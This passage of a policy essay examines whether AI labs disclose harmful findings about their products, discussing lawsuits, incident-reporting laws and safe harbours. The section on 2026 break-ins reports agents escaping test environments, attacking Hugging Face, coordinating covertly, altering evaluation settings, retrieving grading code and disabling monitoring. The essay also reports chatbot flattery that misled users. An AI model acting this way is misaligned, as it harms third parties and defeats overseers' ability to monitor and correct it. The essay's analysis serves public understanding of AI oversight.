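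These figures seem to go against the prediction because they concern present users of one product, but they count people in distress without showing whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are thinking of suicide. The company could also use the figures in its own defence. It called such cases "extremely rare" (Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, 2025) and said it trained its tools to direct people to professional help (ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). The Raines' lawyers could probably have obtained the counts through discovery anyway, and would have learned more from a comparison of heavy and light ChatGPT users who were otherwise similar.

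In March 2025, the MIT Media Lab released the results of a four-week experiment on ChatGPT use, with OpenAI researchers among the co-authors. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended on it more emotionally. The researchers did not control how long people chatted, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. Still, OpenAI had voluntarily taken part in a study that produced an unwelcome finding about its main product.

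Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites the study to support the claim that ChatGPT is addictive, and credits the study to MIT alone. It also cites a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University about AI in general, in which office workers reported that using AI reduced their critical thinking.

Plaintiffs have also used OpenAI's public admission about flattery against it. In April 2025 the company acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida quotes the statement in its lawsuit, and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes it in a private case. But users could see the flattery for themselves, so OpenAI would have gained little by denying it.

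Much of Florida's other evidence comes from outside studies, news reports, advertisements and conversations that users had saved. ChatGPT had persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. Plaintiffs suing Meta needed discovery to learn what the company's researchers knew, but many people who sue OpenAI already have transcripts of what ChatGPT wrote to them. Keeping research secret therefore protects an AI lab less than it protected Meta, at least in cases about a single user.

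### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so the company could hardly have kept the attack secret.

OpenAI could still choose how much to explain. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), which describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicating on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joining the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI could instead have had lawyers run an inquiry and claimed privilege over it, as the chromium makers did with their consultants. California later used the same two figures in its lawsuit against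 OpenAI, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

OpenAI also disclosed events that had no outside victim. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) quotes the company's account of five agents that ran commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These disclosures are better evidence against the predictions than the Hugging Face announcement, because outsiders were much less likely to find out about the events. But by then officials were investigating and employees knew what had happened, so staying silent would have been risky.

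Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September, starting nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but an error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

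The order of these disclosures fits the predictions. Once OpenAI had admitted one break-in, security teams and reporters were more likely to find others, and a lab that reported the same fault looked less unusual. But Anthropic was harder on itself than it had to be. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, when it could have blamed the connection error alone.

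### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the break-ins on 16 November 2026 and used the company's own findings in its case. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Bonta cited the October disclosure about monitoring and a research report, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta adds that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

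California's legal claims against OpenAI rest on other conduct, which Vinyas (2026) lists in *Vinyas's Shortform*: misleading the public about safety, building highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and creating a public nuisance. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation, the profits from these practices, and a court order to end them. The published findings help the state show what OpenAI knew, much as internal studies did in New Mexico's case against Meta.

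California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). According to the state, the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misaligned behaviour. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major lab had identified.

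No court has ruled on these accusations. If California is right, OpenAI published general conclusions and held back the records of individual incidents, which roughly matches the predictions. But lawyers for any large company might answer a subpoena narrowly, and some redactions may hide details that hackers could use.

Other plaintiffs have used the disclosures. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) describes the suits as citing the company's recent admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. One of the groups, Public Citizen, had petitioned OSHA over chromium in 1993. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive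 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with examples that involve only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lab could become a defendant without having supplied the leading evidence.

OpenAI would have faced lawsuits even without these disclosures. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company was already fighting more than a dozen cases over deaths and other harm. Florida sued seven weeks before OpenAI announced the break-in. The disclosures added new claims and evidence to an existing dispute.

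The break-ins also differ from the Meta cases. Meta's surveys recorded harm that its products might be doing, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety evaluation. Bonta objects that OpenAI deliberately removes protections while it experiments. Testers often have to do this, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. A court that penalised weak containment would encourage safer tests, but if it penalised any test without the usual protections, labs would learn less about what their models can do. Vinyas notes that the remedies in other states' suits range from duties to disclose incidents to a halt on further evaluation or development until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

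### Secrecy for security

Some findings are dangerous to publish. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, the two labs said they had restricted access to certain findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both labs to pause this research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), but the labs did not announce a pause.

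Fear of liability is a poor explanation for this secrecy. The weaknesses are in other people's encryption, and a lab that published them would win scientific credit. The labs also told the government and admitted publicly that they were withholding something. A company that fears lawsuits usually wants to hide even the existence of a finding from officials, as DuPont did with its tests of tap water.

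Anthropic's other work on encryption suggests that it sorts findings by how useful they would be to attackers. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) that the attack did not break the American standards.

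Labs can also use security as an excuse to withhold findings. A lab that is being sued over its models' hacking skills has a legal reason to say little about them, as well as a security reason. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the lab informed the people who could fix the weakness, whether it gave officials the details, and whether it will publish once a fix exists. As far as outsiders can tell, the labs have done the first two for their cryptography findings, but it is too early to judge the third.

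### Unflattering findings and what they cost

Anthropic has published unwelcome findings about its own product without being forced to by a lawsuit or a leak. Saunders describes a study from January 2026 in which people who had let Claude make very personal decisions for them later regretted it. In another experiment, junior engineers who used Claude's coding tool were not much faster at their tasks and understood the work less well when quizzed. Both findings concern harm to current users, which labs would presumably be most reluctant to discuss.

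Publishing such results may harm a company less than it seems to. Saunders argues that Anthropic has built its brand partly on releasing bad news, so the papers may attract customers and staff who value candour. States had sued OpenAI, but not Anthropic, over its chatbot, so Anthropic's papers had less chance of being used in court. OpenAI's part in the loneliness study and its reports on its agents are stronger evidence against the predictions, because states later used the study and the reports in lawsuits. But OpenAI may not have expected this when it published them, especially the loneliness study, which came out before the Raine case.

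The two labs faced much the same laws but differed in what they released about their users and the economy, so regulatory threat alone can't explain the difference. Saunders also points out that Anthropic is selective in its own way, and that one internal survey of its staff became public through a leak.

All these examples come from lab publications or leaks, so we can't tell what share of bad findings stays private. The predictions are fairly accurate about timing, since most of the larger disclosures came after a lawsuit, a user complaint or a call from a victim. They are less accurate about content. OpenAI and Anthropic both published information about their own products that they could have withheld for longer, while OpenAI reportedly held back research on questions that carried little legal risk, such as who uses ChatGPT.

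### Duties to report, audit and get approval

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody dies or is hurt, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

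The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. Agents that disable monitoring come closer to the exception, so the October disclosure may have been less voluntary than it seemed.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

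Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

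| Rule | What happens to a lab that doesn't look for a hazard | Likely effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports (California, New York) | It has less to report | Discourages looking, unless outsiders would find the incident anyway |
| Annual audits (Illinois, from 2028) | The auditor may notice the gap | Encourages looking, if the audit covers more than the lab's own promises |
| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | It may be unable to release the model | Strongly encourages looking for the hazards that the regulator asks about |
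| Evaluators inside labs (SAFE AI Act) | The evaluators may find the hazard first | Makes ignorance harder to keep up |
| Liability to third parties (SAFE AI Act) | It pays if the victim can prove the harm | Encourages looking for traceable harm, such as break-ins |

A duty to report is the weakest of these on its own because, like the chemical makers' duty, it covers only what the lab knows. Reporting rules suit break-ins fairly well, because the victim often notices and a lab that failed to monitor its agents would look worse than one that caught them breaking in. They are less useful for slow harm to users, since none of them would make a lab find out whether its chatbot leaves people lonelier.

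Investors may become another source of pressure. Olson reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to describe their legal risks to buyers. A company can usually do this in general terms, by warning that its models may cause harm and lead to lawsuits. It would have more reason to reveal a particular finding if omitting it made its other statements to investors misleading.

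### Confidential reports and legal protection

Labs might tell regulators more if their reports stayed private. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries. But the exemption gives a lab no immunity for the incident itself, and what a lab tells officials in private can still become public. OpenAI gave the figure of 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office, and the state then put it in a public lawsuit.

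American pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, and those who do so within ten days normally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could protect companies that report near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage, while still allowing victims of a real break-in to sue.

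Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to AI companies' data, including logs of how people use AI systems. They accept that sharing these logs could expose companies to lawsuits, so they think legal safe harbours will probably be necessary. Under such rules, a company that shares its data in an approved way can't be sued for what the data reveal. Without safe harbours, they expect research on AI in use to depend on partnerships between companies and public bodies.

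Such protection would remove a penalty for testing for harm, but it would not give labs a reason to fix what they find. Suppose the law kept the test results out of court for the company in the earlier examples. If the company found harm and did nothing, it would face an expected fine of only 8, so it would pay for a repair only if the repair cost less than 8.

The regulator could require the company to repair any harm it reports, but then the company would again prefer not to look. Confidential reporting therefore works best alongside a duty to test. The duty requires the company to look for harm, and confidentiality makes it safer for staff to write down what they find. A safe harbour for outside researchers partly avoids the problem, because they could look for harm the company would rather not study.

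Protecting findings also has a drawback for the public. If protection had covered OpenAI's reports on its agents, California would have lost some of its evidence about what the company knew. Lawmakers could limit that loss by protecting only findings that a lab reports promptly and acts on, and by requiring the lab to publish a summary once any security risk has passed.
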